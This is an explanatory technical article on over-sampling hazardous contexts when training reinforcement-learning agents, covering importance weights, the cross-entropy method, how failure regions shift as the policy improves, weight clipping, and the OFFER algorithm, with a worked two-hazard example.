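# Tracking failure regions that shift as a learning policy improves

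## How training on sampled hazards works, and why the target moves

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the software that steers a robot or a car, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator, for a limited time called an episode, and the rewards it collects add up to the episode's return. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase returns. An agent that must not crash or fall over often has an acceptable average return already but still fails in a few rare conditions. It learns about those conditions only by encountering them, which happens very rarely once the agent is fairly good.

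Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. After 300,000 episodes of training it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so another 300,000 at that level of skill would have contained about three falls. Even measuring a small failure probability $\mu$ to within a relative error $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(\mu\varepsilon^2)$ episodes with plain sampling, according to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022). For one failure in a billion and an error of 10%, that comes to $10^{11}$ episodes.

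### Over-sampling, and how to undo it

Trainers who work in simulation can get round this because they control part of what makes an episode hard. The conditions at the start of an episode (the wind, the road, the behaviour of the driver ahead) are its context, $c$. Contexts have a natural distribution $p(c)$, which the agent would meet if nobody interfered. A trainer who wants more hard episodes draws contexts from a different distribution, the proposal $q(c)$. The sampler is the procedure that chooses and updates the proposal. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) give the example of a self-driving car whose trainers by default pick the hour of each drive uniformly at random. If some hours turn out to be riskier, they can send the car out more often at those hours.

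This distorts what the agent learns. An agent that trains mostly in gales will come to treat a gale as ordinary weather. The standard correction is to multiply whatever one measures in context $c$ by the importance weight $w(c) = p(c)/q(c)$. For any quantity $h(c)$, whether a failure count, a return or the gradient that updates the policy, the average under the proposal then equals the average under the natural distribution:

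$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[w(c)\,h(c)] = \sum_c q(c)\,\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}\,h(c)$$
$$= \sum_c p(c)\,h(c) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[h(c)].$$

If gales make up 1% of natural episodes, and the agent fails in half of them and never otherwise, the true failure rate is 0.5%. A thousand natural episodes then contain about five failures. A proposal with gales in half of its episodes produces about 250 failures per thousand, each with weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. These weights sum to about 5, and dividing by a thousand again gives a failure rate of about 0.5%, but the estimate is based on fifty times as many failures.

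The cancellation works only if $q(c)$ is positive wherever $p(c)h(c)$ is nonzero, because weighting can't make up for a context that the proposal never draws. Drawing such a context very rarely is nearly as bad, because the estimate stays right on average but depends on an occasional episode with an enormous weight. A proposal that covers the contexts where the agent fails avoids both problems.

### The cross-entropy method

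Usually nobody knows in advance which contexts those are. The cross-entropy method (CEM) finds them by repeated fitting. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, trace it to a 1997 algorithm for estimating the probabilities of rare events in random networks. To use it on training contexts, the trainer picks a family of distributions $q_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$, one member of which is the natural distribution, and a target level $\gamma$ such that any return at or below $\gamma$ counts as a failure. Then:

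1. Draw $N$ contexts from the current proposal (at the start, from $p$) and run one episode in each.
2. Sort the episodes by return and keep the worst share $\beta$. If more than that share already falls at or below $\gamma$, keep every episode that does.
3. Give each kept episode its importance weight $w_i = p(c_i)/q_\phi(c_i)$.
4. Refit the proposal by choosing the $\phi$ that maximises $\sum_i w_i \log q_\phi(c_i)$ over the kept episodes.
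5. Repeat with the new proposal until the cut-off in step 2 has come down to $\gamma$.

Step 4 uses weighted maximum likelihood to choose the parameters that make the kept contexts most probable. If the family is Gaussian, the new mean and variance are the weighted mean and variance of those contexts.

Fitting to the worst share $\beta$ of each batch lets the method start even if the first batch contains no failures. De Boer and colleagues show this on a small network of five links with random lengths, where the rare event is that the shortest route is longer than 2, so the worst samples are those with the highest values. With batches of 1,000 and $\beta$ at 10%, the cut-off rose from 0.58 to 1.03, 1.50 and 1.92, and reached 2 at the fifth iteration. A final 100,000 weighted samples gave an estimated probability of 1.34 in 100,000 with a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million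 samples for the same precision. The fit also identified, from the samples alone, which links matter, raising the mean length of one almost sevenfold and leaving another nearly unchanged.

The weights in step 3 make the fit approximate the natural distribution restricted to failures, so each hazard keeps the share of failures that it would have in the world. Without them, each refit would move towards the worst samples from the previous proposal. De Boer and colleagues omit the weights on purpose when they use the method to search for a single best solution, and in many of those applications the distribution ends up on one point.

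In an appendix, Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate the method on a toy problem with a fixed target. The context is a number between 0 and 1, uniform under the natural distribution, and the return equals that number, so the worst 10% of episodes are those below 0.1 and their mean is 0.05. The proposals are Beta distributions on the same interval with parameters $(2\phi, 2-2\phi)$, so the mean is $\phi$, and $\phi = 0.5$ gives the uniform distribution. Each batch has 1,000 samples, a fifth of which are reference samples always drawn from the natural distribution, and $\beta$ is 50%. The first refit uses the worst half of a uniform batch, which lies below 0.5 and averages 0.25, so $\phi$ drops from 0.5 to about 0.25. The sample mean reached 0.05 in about two iterations and stayed near there for the rest of the ten-step run, even though no Beta distribution can reproduce the true target, since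 each one spreads some probability over the whole interval.

That 0.05 is an instance of a quantity that recurs throughout the field, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a return $R$ and a share $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid R \le Q_\alpha(R)\,],$$

where $Q_\alpha(R)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, the level that a share $\alpha$ of returns does not exceed. In words, it is the average over the worst $\alpha$ of episodes, or of tasks where the agent faces many. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the plain mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero it becomes the single worst case. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, prefer it to the worst case partly because some worst cases are inevitable, like a fatal outcome in certain medical treatments, and an agent that trains only on those may learn nothing useful.

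CVaR also shows why over-sampling helps. The usual training method runs a batch of episodes and updates the policy on only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. With 400 episodes and $\alpha$ at 5%, the update uses 20 and discards 380. In the 2022 paper, Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most $\alpha$ times its former value, here a twentieth. In practice, the proposal distribution only approximates the tail, so the gain is smaller.

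### Once the policy learns

So far we have assumed that a context that is bad now will stay equally bad. This holds for a network of random links, which does not improve between batches. An agent in training does improve, so a context where it fails now may not be as bad later.

Write $f_\theta(c)$ for the probability that the agent fails in context $c$ when its policy has parameters $\theta$. The failure region is the set of contexts where $f_\theta$ is high. If one collected failures under natural conditions and looked at their contexts, Bayes' rule says that the contexts would follow

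$$q^*_\theta(c) = \frac{p(c)\,f_\theta(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,f_\theta(c')}.$$

This is the ideal proposal that the CEM approximates when its target is failure. It weights each context by the product of how common it is, $p(c)$, and how dangerous it is for the current agent, $f_\theta(c)$. Policy updates leave $p(c)$ fixed but change $f_\theta(c)$, and so they change $q^*_\theta$ too. The only exception is an update that scales $f_\theta(c)$ by the same constant in every context, because the constant cancels when $q^*_\theta$ is normalized. There is no reason to expect such a uniform change from an update computed on a particular batch of bad episodes.

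The ideal proposal depends on its purpose, though. If the aim is to estimate the failure rate with the least variance, and chance still affects the outcome after the context is set, Uesato and colleagues show that the best proposal is proportional to $p(c)\sqrt{f_\theta(c)}$. Take two equally common contexts, one in which the agent always fails and one in which it fails 1% of the time. The distribution of failures has them in the ratio 100 to 1, while the least-variance proposal draws them 10 to 1, because outcomes in the second context are noisy and need more episodes. When the context determines the outcome, $f_\theta(c)$ is 0 or 1 and equals its square root, so the two proposals are the same.

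Training calls for a different proposal again. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from one used in earlier driving research, proportional to $p(c)$ times the size of the gradient that an episode in $c$ contributes. An unavoidable crash has a high $f_\theta$ but contributes little to learning, whereas a near miss counts as a success and can still contribute a large gradient. He, Tian and colleagues sample by predicted failure risk instead. They acknowledge that this is a stand-in, chosen because risk is what they can learn to predict. The choice matters less for tracking, because all of these proposals depend on the current policy and shift when it changes.

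### Shrinking, reopening, and the worst one left

The simplest way a failure region changes is by shrinking. As the agent trains in crosswinds, it gets better at handling them, and $f_\theta$ falls there. This effect is the starting point for He and colleagues. As a policy improves, uniform sampling finds fewer and fewer of the remaining failures, and fine-tuning stalls because it has too few to train on. A proposal that still targets crosswinds after the agent has mastered them does no harm beyond using episodes on a solved problem.

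A policy can also get worse in a region. Because its capacity and training budget are limited, an update that helps in some contexts may undo a skill needed in others. He and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a small classification task that has one general rule and ten pockets of exceptions near the boundary. They trained identical networks on two pools of 110 examples, each with ten exceptions and a hundred ordinary cases. The first pool drew its exceptions from one pocket and its ordinary cases from ten regions. The second drew its exceptions from all ten pockets and its ordinary cases from one region. On the nine pockets missing from the first pool, the network trained on the second scored 77.2%, against 45.4% for the other. On ordinary cases, it scored 70.8% against 92.4%.

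That experiment compared two training sets rather than following one policy over time, and it did not involve a robot. But a hazard sampler creates the same pressure, since every episode it spends in a hard context is one fewer elsewhere. To guard against this, He and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original policy and switch to the specialist only when the predicted risk is high. Without some such safeguard, training on the reopened hazard may undo the policy's progress on the one it has just fixed, and the two hazards can keep recurring in turn.

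A region's share of the ideal proposal can change even when the agent's failure rate there stays the same. Suppose an agent fails in 30% of ice episodes and 5% of fog episodes, and ice and fog are equally common. The ideal proposal samples six ice episodes for every fog episode. If training cuts the ice failure rate to 1% and leaves the fog rate at 5%, the ideal proposal samples five fog episodes for every ice episode. A trainer who tracked only the failure rate in fog would see no change and no reason to sample fog more often.

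Late in training, the worst remaining region can account for most of the failures. In *BlinkMimic* (2026), a system that trains a humanoid to copy recorded human movements, most late failures came from one clip, a roll on the floor followed by standing up. Reallocating practice reduced three counts of late failures from 23 to 2, from 22 to 10, and from 10 to 2. Repairing the reference frames, anchoring the policy, and giving the learned simulator more real data from the points of failure each failed to help.

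Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, examined whether failures in real training runs mostly become rarer or change in kind. They studied language-model agents that shop on a mock website, carry out household tasks in text, run simulated science experiments and answer questions by searching. They took three neighbouring checkpoints each from early, middle and late training, ran all of them on the same held-out tests, and collected every failed attempt. A second language model wrote a short diagnosis of each failure, and the researchers mapped the diagnoses so that similar ones lay close together. In shopping and search, the failures from each phase formed fairly compact clusters, whose centres moved considerably between early and late training. In the household and science tasks, the clusters were broader and partly overlapped, so some errors persisted, though most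 of the failures still shifted.

This is decent evidence against a fixed list of mistakes that only gets shorter. However, the maps show causes of error rather than contexts, and they show each cause's share of the failures. A cluster can therefore grow because the agent got worse at something or only because its other failures went away. Distinguishing a forgotten skill from a hazard that was always there requires measuring the failure rate in each context repeatedly during training.

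### What a stale proposal costs

A proposal is stale if it was fitted to the failures of an earlier version of the policy. Importance weights keep the estimates correct on average, but a batch is less likely to include the new failures. Suppose fog makes up 5% of natural episodes, and a proposal that has narrowed onto ice draws it 0.1% of the time. A batch of 400 episodes then has only about a one-in-three chance of containing any fog. When a fog episode does appear, it carries a weight of 50 and can swamp the rest of the batch.

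The usual safeguard is to include reference samples, drawn from the natural distribution, in every batch. If they make up a share $\nu$ of the batch, the batch as a whole follows $\nu p + (1-\nu) q$, which is never less than $\nu p$. Weights computed against that mixture therefore cannot exceed $1/\nu$, or 5 when $\nu$ is 20%. Corso and colleagues call this defensive importance sampling and note that it bounds the worst-case variance. In the fog example, it also guarantees about four fog episodes per batch. That is enough to notice a new hazard eventually, but it gives the policy little to learn from, so the sampler still has to shift toward the hazard.

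How much staleness hurts varies with the setting. In *DeliveryGym* (2026), which trains agents to work simulated delivery shifts, a curriculum that kept adjusting to the agent's current weaknesses earned 10% more than one fixed to its initial weaknesses and 18% more than uniform sampling. The fixed curriculum therefore still earned about 7% more than uniform sampling. Staleness did more harm in Li and colleagues' system, which includes a critic, a second model that comments on the agent's attempts and normally learns alongside it. When they froze the critic, the smaller of their two agents dropped from 82.9 to 68.6 on the science tasks, well below the 79.1 it reached with no critic. Stale guidance can therefore be worse than none, although bad advice from a critic may well do more damage than a badly chosen training context.

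A sampler that reacts immediately to a new failure may still take time to improve training. *BlinkMimic* trains its policy partly on imagined episodes that start from a buffer of stored states. When a failure was new, 18.2% of fresh starts targeted it, compared with only 2.5% of imagined starts. This gap lasted until the buffer's contents had been replaced, about 400 iterations later.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed share

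How far the target moves also depends on how the trainer defines a bad episode. The classic CEM counts any return at or below a fixed threshold $\gamma$ as a failure throughout training. The alternative is a quantile, such as the worst 5% of the current policy's returns. Greenberg's software package, described on the PyPI page *The Cross Entropy Method*, supports both.

Under a fixed threshold, failures become rarer as the agent improves. If the failure rate falls from 5% to 0.05%, the average number of failures in a batch of 400 natural episodes falls from 20 to 0.2, or one every five batches. Failures become harder for the sampler to find, which is the problem over-sampling was meant to solve. In return, the definition of failure stays fixed and training has a natural end, because a context enters the target only if the agent fails there, and once failures stop there is nothing left to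 sample.

When a quantile defines hazards as the worst 5% of episodes, a batch of 400 natural episodes always supplies 20. But the threshold rises as the agent improves, so a drive that counted as acceptable early in training may fall in the bottom 5% later, even though the drive itself is no different. Each time the agent learns to handle one hazard, the next worst contexts take its place, whether or not anyone would call them failures. Even if all the agent's returns lie between 97 and 100, the sampler will keep targeting the lowest 5%. If some crashes are unavoidable, they will stay in that group permanently.

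With a quantile target, the sampler also has to re-estimate the cut-off after each policy update, because the cut-off depends on how the current policy performs under natural conditions. Most of the batch comes from the proposal, which is deliberately worse than natural, so the sampler has to estimate the cut-off either from the reference samples or by weighting the others. Unlike the textbook version, the dynamic-target CEM re-estimates the cut-off at every step. CVaR's definition includes a quantile, so training for it means tracking a changing cut-off as well as changing failures.

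## A worked example with two hazards

The following invented numbers illustrate the problem with a stale proposal. Suppose hazards A and B each occur in 1% of natural episodes, never together, and the agent never fails in the other 98%. At first, its policy fails in 90% of A episodes and 10% of B episodes. After training that concentrates on A, the policy fails in 2% of A episodes and 40% of B episodes.

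| | Hazard A | Hazard B | All natural episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Failure rate before training | 90% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Failure rate after training | 2% | 40% | 0.42% |
| Ideal proposal before training | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Ideal proposal after training | 0.05 | 0.95 | |

The ideal proposal samples each hazard in proportion to its frequency times its failure rate, which is the CEM's target. After training, A contributes 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the overall failure rate and B contributes 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, so B should get about 95% of the episodes.

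Real policies also get worse at one thing while improving at another, though usually by less than in this example. He et al. fine-tuned a robot policy on demonstrations selected for high predicted risk and tested it, without its fallback policy, on four groups of simulated tasks. Its failure rate fell from 1.87% to 1.40% in one group and from 2.13% to 1.93% in another. It rose in the other two, from 0.53% to 1.00% and from 2.93% to 4.20%, and the average went up. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen demonstrations also raised the failure rates in those two groups, but only to 0.60% and 3.27%.

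### The false impression of progress

Suppose the sampler keeps its original proposal, 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, throughout training. Before training, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of sampled episodes end in failure. After training, the share is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 5.8%.

Failures in the training batches therefore fall by a factor of 14. Under natural conditions they fall only by a factor of 2.4, from 1.0% to 0.42%, and failures in B quadruple. The drop is larger in the batches because nine in ten of their episodes test the hazard that the agent has just mastered.

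Refitting the proposal doesn't make the raw count more meaningful. With about 5% of episodes on A and 95% on B, the observed failure share rises from 5.8% to 38%, even though the trained policy hasn't changed.

### What the importance weights recover

Importance weights correct the failure-rate estimate. Under the stale proposal, an A episode has weight 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, and a B episode has weight 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. A batch of 400 contains on average 360 A episodes with 7.2 failures and 40 B episodes with 16 failures. The weighted failures add up to 0.08 + 1.6 = 1.68, and dividing by 400 gives 0.42%, the true rate.

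But the agent is now learning about B, the source of 95% of its remaining failures, from 40 episodes, a tenth of the batch. The estimate is also noisier than it needs to be, because it depends mostly on those episodes.

How much noisier the estimate becomes depends on the purpose of the proposal. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017) proves the general form of the previous section's square-root rule for the least-variance proposal. In this example, the rule puts a weight of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B before training, and 0.18 on A and 0.82 on B after it. The table gives the standard error of the failure estimate from one batch of 400 after training, as a percentage of the true value of 0.42%.

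| Proposal | Share on A | Share on B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 0.01 | 0.01 | 77% |
| Stale CEM target | 0.90 | 0.10 | 23% |
| Stale least-variance proposal | 0.75 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Current CEM target | 0.05 | 0.95 | 10% |
| Current least-variance proposal | 0.18 | 0.82 | 8% |

The stale proposal is still far better than natural sampling, as long as it covers both hazards and the weights are exact, but it needs nearly six times as many episodes as the refitted one for the same precision. The least-variance proposal loses less efficiency as the policy changes, because taking the square root kept more episodes on B when B looked like the minor hazard. This is a reason to use a flatter proposal than the CEM's target whenever the policy is changing quickly.

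Uneven weights cause a similar loss of information in real evaluations. He et al. tested their method on a physical robot arm in 50 weighted trials, which carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

### Clipping the weights changes the objective

Very large weights make training unstable, so trainers often clip them. Greenberg and colleagues clip theirs to the range from 1/5 to 5. Both weights in the example, 0.011 and 0.1, are below that range, so clipping raises both to 0.2. A and B episodes now have equal weights, but the sampler draws nine A episodes for every B episode, so A counts nine times as much as B in the training objective, even though the two hazards are equally common in the world.

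The general formula is simple. A context's influence on the objective is its probability under the proposal times its weight. With exact weights the proposal cancels out and leaves $p(c)$. With clipped weights the influence is

$$q(c)\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{p(c)}{q(c)},\ \tfrac15,\ 5\right) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(p(c),\ \tfrac15 q(c),\ 5q(c)\right),$$

which is the natural probability forced into a band around the proposal's. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) derives the same identity for the tokens on which a language model trains. In the example, A's influence is 0.18 and B's is 0.02, where both should be 0.01.

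This can make a bad update look good. Suppose an update would cut the failure rate in A by one percentage point and raise it in B by five. The true failure rate would rise by 0.04 points. Under the clipped objective, the gain is 0.18 × 1 = 0.18 and the loss is 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, so the objective favours the update. If the sampler then catches up and moves to 0.05 and 0.95, B counts about 19 times as much as A, and the objective disfavours the same update, even though the trainer has not changed what the agent is supposed to achieve.

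Clipping also brings back the false impression of progress. Since every weight is 0.2, the estimated failure rate is a fifth of the raw share and falls from 16.4% to 1.16%, again by a factor of 14.

Here the floor pushes the estimate up, to nearly three times the true rate. People usually discuss clipping as a cap on large weights, and *Double Clipping* (2023) proves that a cap always biases the estimate downwards if the measured quantity is never negative.

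The floor is likely to matter in practice, judging by Greenberg and colleagues' variance proof. If a sampler drew exactly from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, every episode would have weight $\alpha$. They train with $\alpha$ at 5% or 1%, so a perfect sampler's weights would all lie below the floor of 20%. Clipping equal weights is harmless because it multiplies them all by the same number, which only rescales the gradient. But when the proposal is stale, the weights differ and the clip flattens the differences, which shifts the objective. Their agents trained successfully with this clip, so the distortion need not ruin a run, but their convergence proof uses the exact weights.

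Defensive importance sampling weights each sample against the whole mixture of natural and proposal samples, which caps the weights without imposing a floor. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) recommends such mixtures. If a fifth of the batch is natural, the maximum weight is the same as the clip's. A's weight becomes about 0.014 and B's about 0.12, and both hazards again have their true influence of 0.01. The standard error rises only from 23% to 26%. In this example, the clip has no obvious advantage over the mixture.

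### When the proposal loses B altogether

So far the stale proposal has kept a tenth of its episodes on B, but it could easily have kept none. In the first natural batch of 400 episodes, before any training, the agent fails in B only 0.4 times on average, so there is a 67% chance that it doesn't fail there at all. If it doesn't, a sampler that refits to the failures alone would set B's probability to zero. It would then draw no more B episodes, so no later refit or reweighting could bring B back.

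This is dangerous because the estimate looks fine. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) showed that a standard recipe for importance sampling can do worse than plain sampling when a rare event can happen in more than one way. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the error can also go undetected. In its example, the context is a standard normal variable, there is one failure region in each tail, and the proposal is centred on the edge of one region.

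In this example, failures occur above 4 or below −3, and the proposal is centred on 4. The true failure probability is about 0.14%. The proposal reaches the lower region about once in 800 billion draws, so in practice the estimate settles at the upper region's share, about 0.003%. The samples agree closely, so the usual error calculation does not reveal the problem. The estimator is unbiased, but that does not help in a run too short to reach the lower region. Arief and colleagues warn that this can happen with the CEM whenever its family of distributions is too simple or its fit has not converged.

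Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) measured a milder version of this problem in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They estimated how often a small language model writes a toxic story, using two methods that learn a proposal for stories above a toxicity threshold. At the original threshold, both methods were within 8% of the reference value. The researchers then lowered the threshold in three steps, so that more stories counted as failures, and reused the old samples. The estimates were too low by 16–20% after the first step, 36–37% after the second and 58–61% after the third. The definition of failure changed here rather than the policy, but in both cases the sampler's samples come from where the failures used to be.

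One precaution is to use only proposals that give every context some probability. Greenberg and colleagues do this, and their convergence proof requires it. But the probability can still be so small that it is effectively zero. If the proposal draws B once in a million episodes, a failure in B appears about once in 6,250 batches of 400, and the clip would cut its weight from 10,000 to 5.

Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, found a related problem with Gaussian proposals. The best cross-entropy fit matches the spread of the failures, so it can become narrow enough to give the estimate infinite variance. They prevent this by requiring every component to keep more than half the natural variance in every direction. They add that finite variance doesn't make an estimate reliable with a realistic number of samples.

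### How long reference samples take to find B

B keeps turning up in the reference samples at its natural rate, whatever the proposal does. A batch of $n$ reference samples contains an average of $n\,p(B)\,f(B)$ B failures. When this average is small, the mean wait for a B failure is about $1/(n\,p(B)\,f(B))$ batches.

If 20 of the 400 episodes in each batch are reference samples and the other 380 all come from A, each batch contains on average 20 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.08 failures in B, or about one every 13 batches. That delay is tolerable in a run of several hundred batches, but the estimated failure rate is badly misleading until a B failure appears. There is a 45% chance that ten batches in a row contain no B failure. Those ten batches would contain about 76 failures in A and give an estimated failure rate of 0.02%, with a standard error of about 0.002%, while the true rate is 0.42%, 21 times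 higher.

When a failure in B appears, that one episode has a weight of 20, with weights computed against the whole mixture, while all of the batch's A failures together have a weight of about 0.08. The batch's estimated failure rate jumps to 5%, and a refit to the failures would move almost the entire proposal to B. The delay is therefore entirely in detecting a B failure, unless the trainer adds to it by discarding such a batch as an outlier or smoothing the refits heavily.

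If B instead occurs in one natural episode in 10,000, with the same 40% failure rate, the average falls to 20 × 0.0001 × 0.4 = 0.0008 failures per batch, and the wait grows to about 1,250 batches. Greenberg and colleagues trained for 250 steps on one of their benchmarks and 500 on another, with one batch per step. A run of 250 batches would have an 82% chance of ending with no B failures among its reference samples. Their setting of 80 reference samples per batch cuts the wait to about 310 batches. If every episode in the batch were natural, the wait would still be about 63 batches, and there would be no over-sampling.

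Reference samples therefore protect against moderately rare hazards but do little about very rare ones. The hazards in Greenberg and colleagues' driving benchmark are common enough for reference samples to help. Its rarest event, a sudden hard brake by the car ahead, has a 0.2% probability each time that car chooses an action, and the car chooses 20 times per episode. About 4% of natural episodes contain a hard brake, or about three of the 80 reference samples in every batch.

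A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 episodes can still matter. In the example, it would cause about a sixth of the remaining failures, and a larger share as the agent improved further on A. If its failures were also much worse than A's, a count of failures would understate its importance.

A better safeguard against a known hazard is to reserve a share of the batch for it. Glasserman and Wang's remedy similarly gives explicit weight to the less likely routes to failure. If 5% of each batch goes to B, the agent meets it in 20 episodes and fails in about eight, however rare B is naturally. A trainer who doesn't know the hazard can spread the reserve evenly over all the candidate contexts, as He and colleagues do for a four-legged robot walking over 10,000 patches of terrain. But a hazard confined to one patch then gets at most one in 10,000 of the reserve's draws, which is B's natural rate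 in the harder version of the example.

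## OFFER: learning the policy and the sampler in one loop

The idea of a sampler that learns alongside the agent predates the methods described so far. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) treated the easier case, in which the trainer already knows which states count as rare events and how often they naturally occur. The trainer can change that frequency in the simulator but nothing else. The paper's examples are events that occur regardless of what the agent does, such as a failed link in a telecommunications network.

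Their method adapts this one frequency. For each state it keeps two running estimates: $T$, the part of the expected future reward that comes from rare events, and $U$, the part that comes from everything else. It then sets the simulated probability of a rare event to

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{|T|}{|T|+|U|}$$

and uses importance weights to undo the change. If rare events account for 30% of the expected cost from some state, they follow that state 30% of the time in simulation. A small constant $\delta$ keeps the probability between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, so that neither kind of event disappears from the data.

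Frank and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the estimated values converge to the correct ones, and the simulated probability converges to the value given by the formula if that value lies within the limits. In their main test, they used a simple rule to manage a network linking ten cities with no spare routes, so any broken link cut off traffic. Each link's natural failure rate was about once in 1,460 days. The sampler raised this rate to about once in 54 days, and the estimate of the rule's value converged much faster than with standard learning.

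Frank (2009), in a master's thesis also titled *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, then had the agent learn to design the ten-city network from scratch. It learned no faster with the sampler than without it. Frank's explanation is that the agent first built far too many links and pruned them later. In a densely connected network, a broken link doesn't cut any city off, so the agent learned nothing from over-sampling broken links. This is a simple case of a stale hazard list, because the failures were as frequent as ever but no longer mattered for the policies the agent was trying.

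### The loop

Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, dropped the assumption that the trainer knows the hazard. OFFER stands for off-environment reinforcement learning, and it needs only some adjustable simulator settings, such as wind or friction. Ciosek and Whiteson point out that a trainer may know that tornadoes destabilise a helicopter without knowing whether they matter for choosing a policy, or which settings would produce one. OFFER learns the proposal while the policy is changing:

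1. Draw a context from the current proposal $q_\phi$ and run one episode with the current policy.
2. Compute the episode's policy gradient $g$, multiply it by the importance weight $w(c)$, and update the policy.
3. Use the same episode to adjust $\phi$ so that the weighted gradients become less noisy.
4. Repeat with the new policy and the new proposal.

Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, the policy gradient from one episode is

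$$g = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat u_t,$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\hat u_t$ estimates how much better than expected things went afterwards. The update makes actions that turned out well more likely. If the proposal also alters random events during the episode, the weight becomes a product with one ratio for each of them.

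Penalties in a rare event may be a thousand times larger than ordinary ones, so no single learning rate suits both. Ciosek and Whiteson therefore adjust step 2 by dividing each parameter's gradient by a running average of the estimated second derivative for that parameter. The second derivative also grows with the penalties, so the division cancels their scale.

For step 3 they need a single number for the noise. The gradient has one component per policy parameter, so its noise is a covariance matrix, and they minimise the trace of that matrix, which is the sum of the components' variances:

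$$\operatorname{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{q_\phi}[w g] = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\!\left[w(c)^2\,\|g\|^2\right] - \|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2.$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected return under natural conditions. The weights keep the average gradient the same under every proposal, so the last term does not depend on $\phi$. Differentiating the first term gives the direction in which one episode moves the proposal:

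$$w(c)^2\,\|g\|^2\,\nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(c).$$

Each episode therefore raises the probability of its own context, in proportion to the squared size of its weighted gradient. The CEM's refit also raises the probability of the contexts it keeps, but OFFER uses no cut-off to decide which episodes are bad and does not wait for a batch before updating.

If the proposal could take any shape, the trace would be smallest at

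$$q^*_\theta(c) \propto p(c)\,G_\theta(c), \qquad G_\theta(c) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|g\|^2 \mid c\right]},$$

where $G_\theta(c)$ is the typical size of an episode's gradient in context $c$. It depends on the current policy in two ways. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ changes whenever the policy does, and $\hat u_t$ measures outcomes under that policy. When an agent learns to handle crosswinds, its penalties there shrink, $G_\theta$ usually falls with them, and the best proposal shifts to other contexts.

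OFFER follows this shift with a slight lag because step 3 uses an episode from before the latest policy update and applies Adam, an optimiser that also averages over earlier episodes.

But a large gradient isn't always useful. If a crash is unavoidable and $\hat u_t$ doesn't account for how bad that context is, the random actions the agent took before the crash are treated as its cause, so the gradient is large but points in a different direction each time. The variance objective allocates more episodes to such a context, which is correct for estimating the gradient but doesn't help the agent learn. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) avoids this by choosing simulator settings according to how much the policy improves after one update. It finds these settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next.

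### The experiments

Ciosek and Whiteson compared OFFER with the same policy updates under natural sampling, averaging 48 runs of each task. Most of their tests modify mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes the landscape shifts to the right, which changes when the car should drive forwards or backwards, and every penalty is multiplied by 1,000.

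In the first version, the policy had separate features for normal and rare episodes, so nothing it learned in one kind carried over to the other. Under natural sampling, the agent got better at normal episodes, but the average penalty hardly improved because these episodes contribute almost nothing to it. OFFER raised the share of rare episodes to about 80% and cut the average penalty substantially, but it learned more slowly on normal episodes.

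In the second version, both kinds of episode shared features, and the policy could not distinguish them. OFFER settled at about 90% rare episodes and again did much better. It started more slowly on normal episodes but soon caught up, because the two landscapes are similar enough that training on one helps with the other.

These shares are about what the formula predicts. If gradients scale with penalties, $G_\theta$ is 1,000 times larger in a rare episode, and the best share is

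$$\frac{0.01 \times 1000}{0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.91.$$

In both versions, however, $\phi$ was a single number, the probability of the rare event, which is the same control that Frank and colleagues assumed. A third version tests discovery better because it had four settings. Two controlled triggers that had to occur together to cause the rare event, and the other two made the road slippery or the car jittery, with milder effects. OFFER learned high probabilities for both triggers, while the other two settings ended up at different values in different runs.

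In the last task, a simulated robot arm with three joints had to reach a target. Usually a nearby wall was out of the way, but occasionally it stood close to the arm, and hitting it brought a large penalty. OFFER learned a policy that avoided the wall even when it was close, while natural sampling failed to solve the task.

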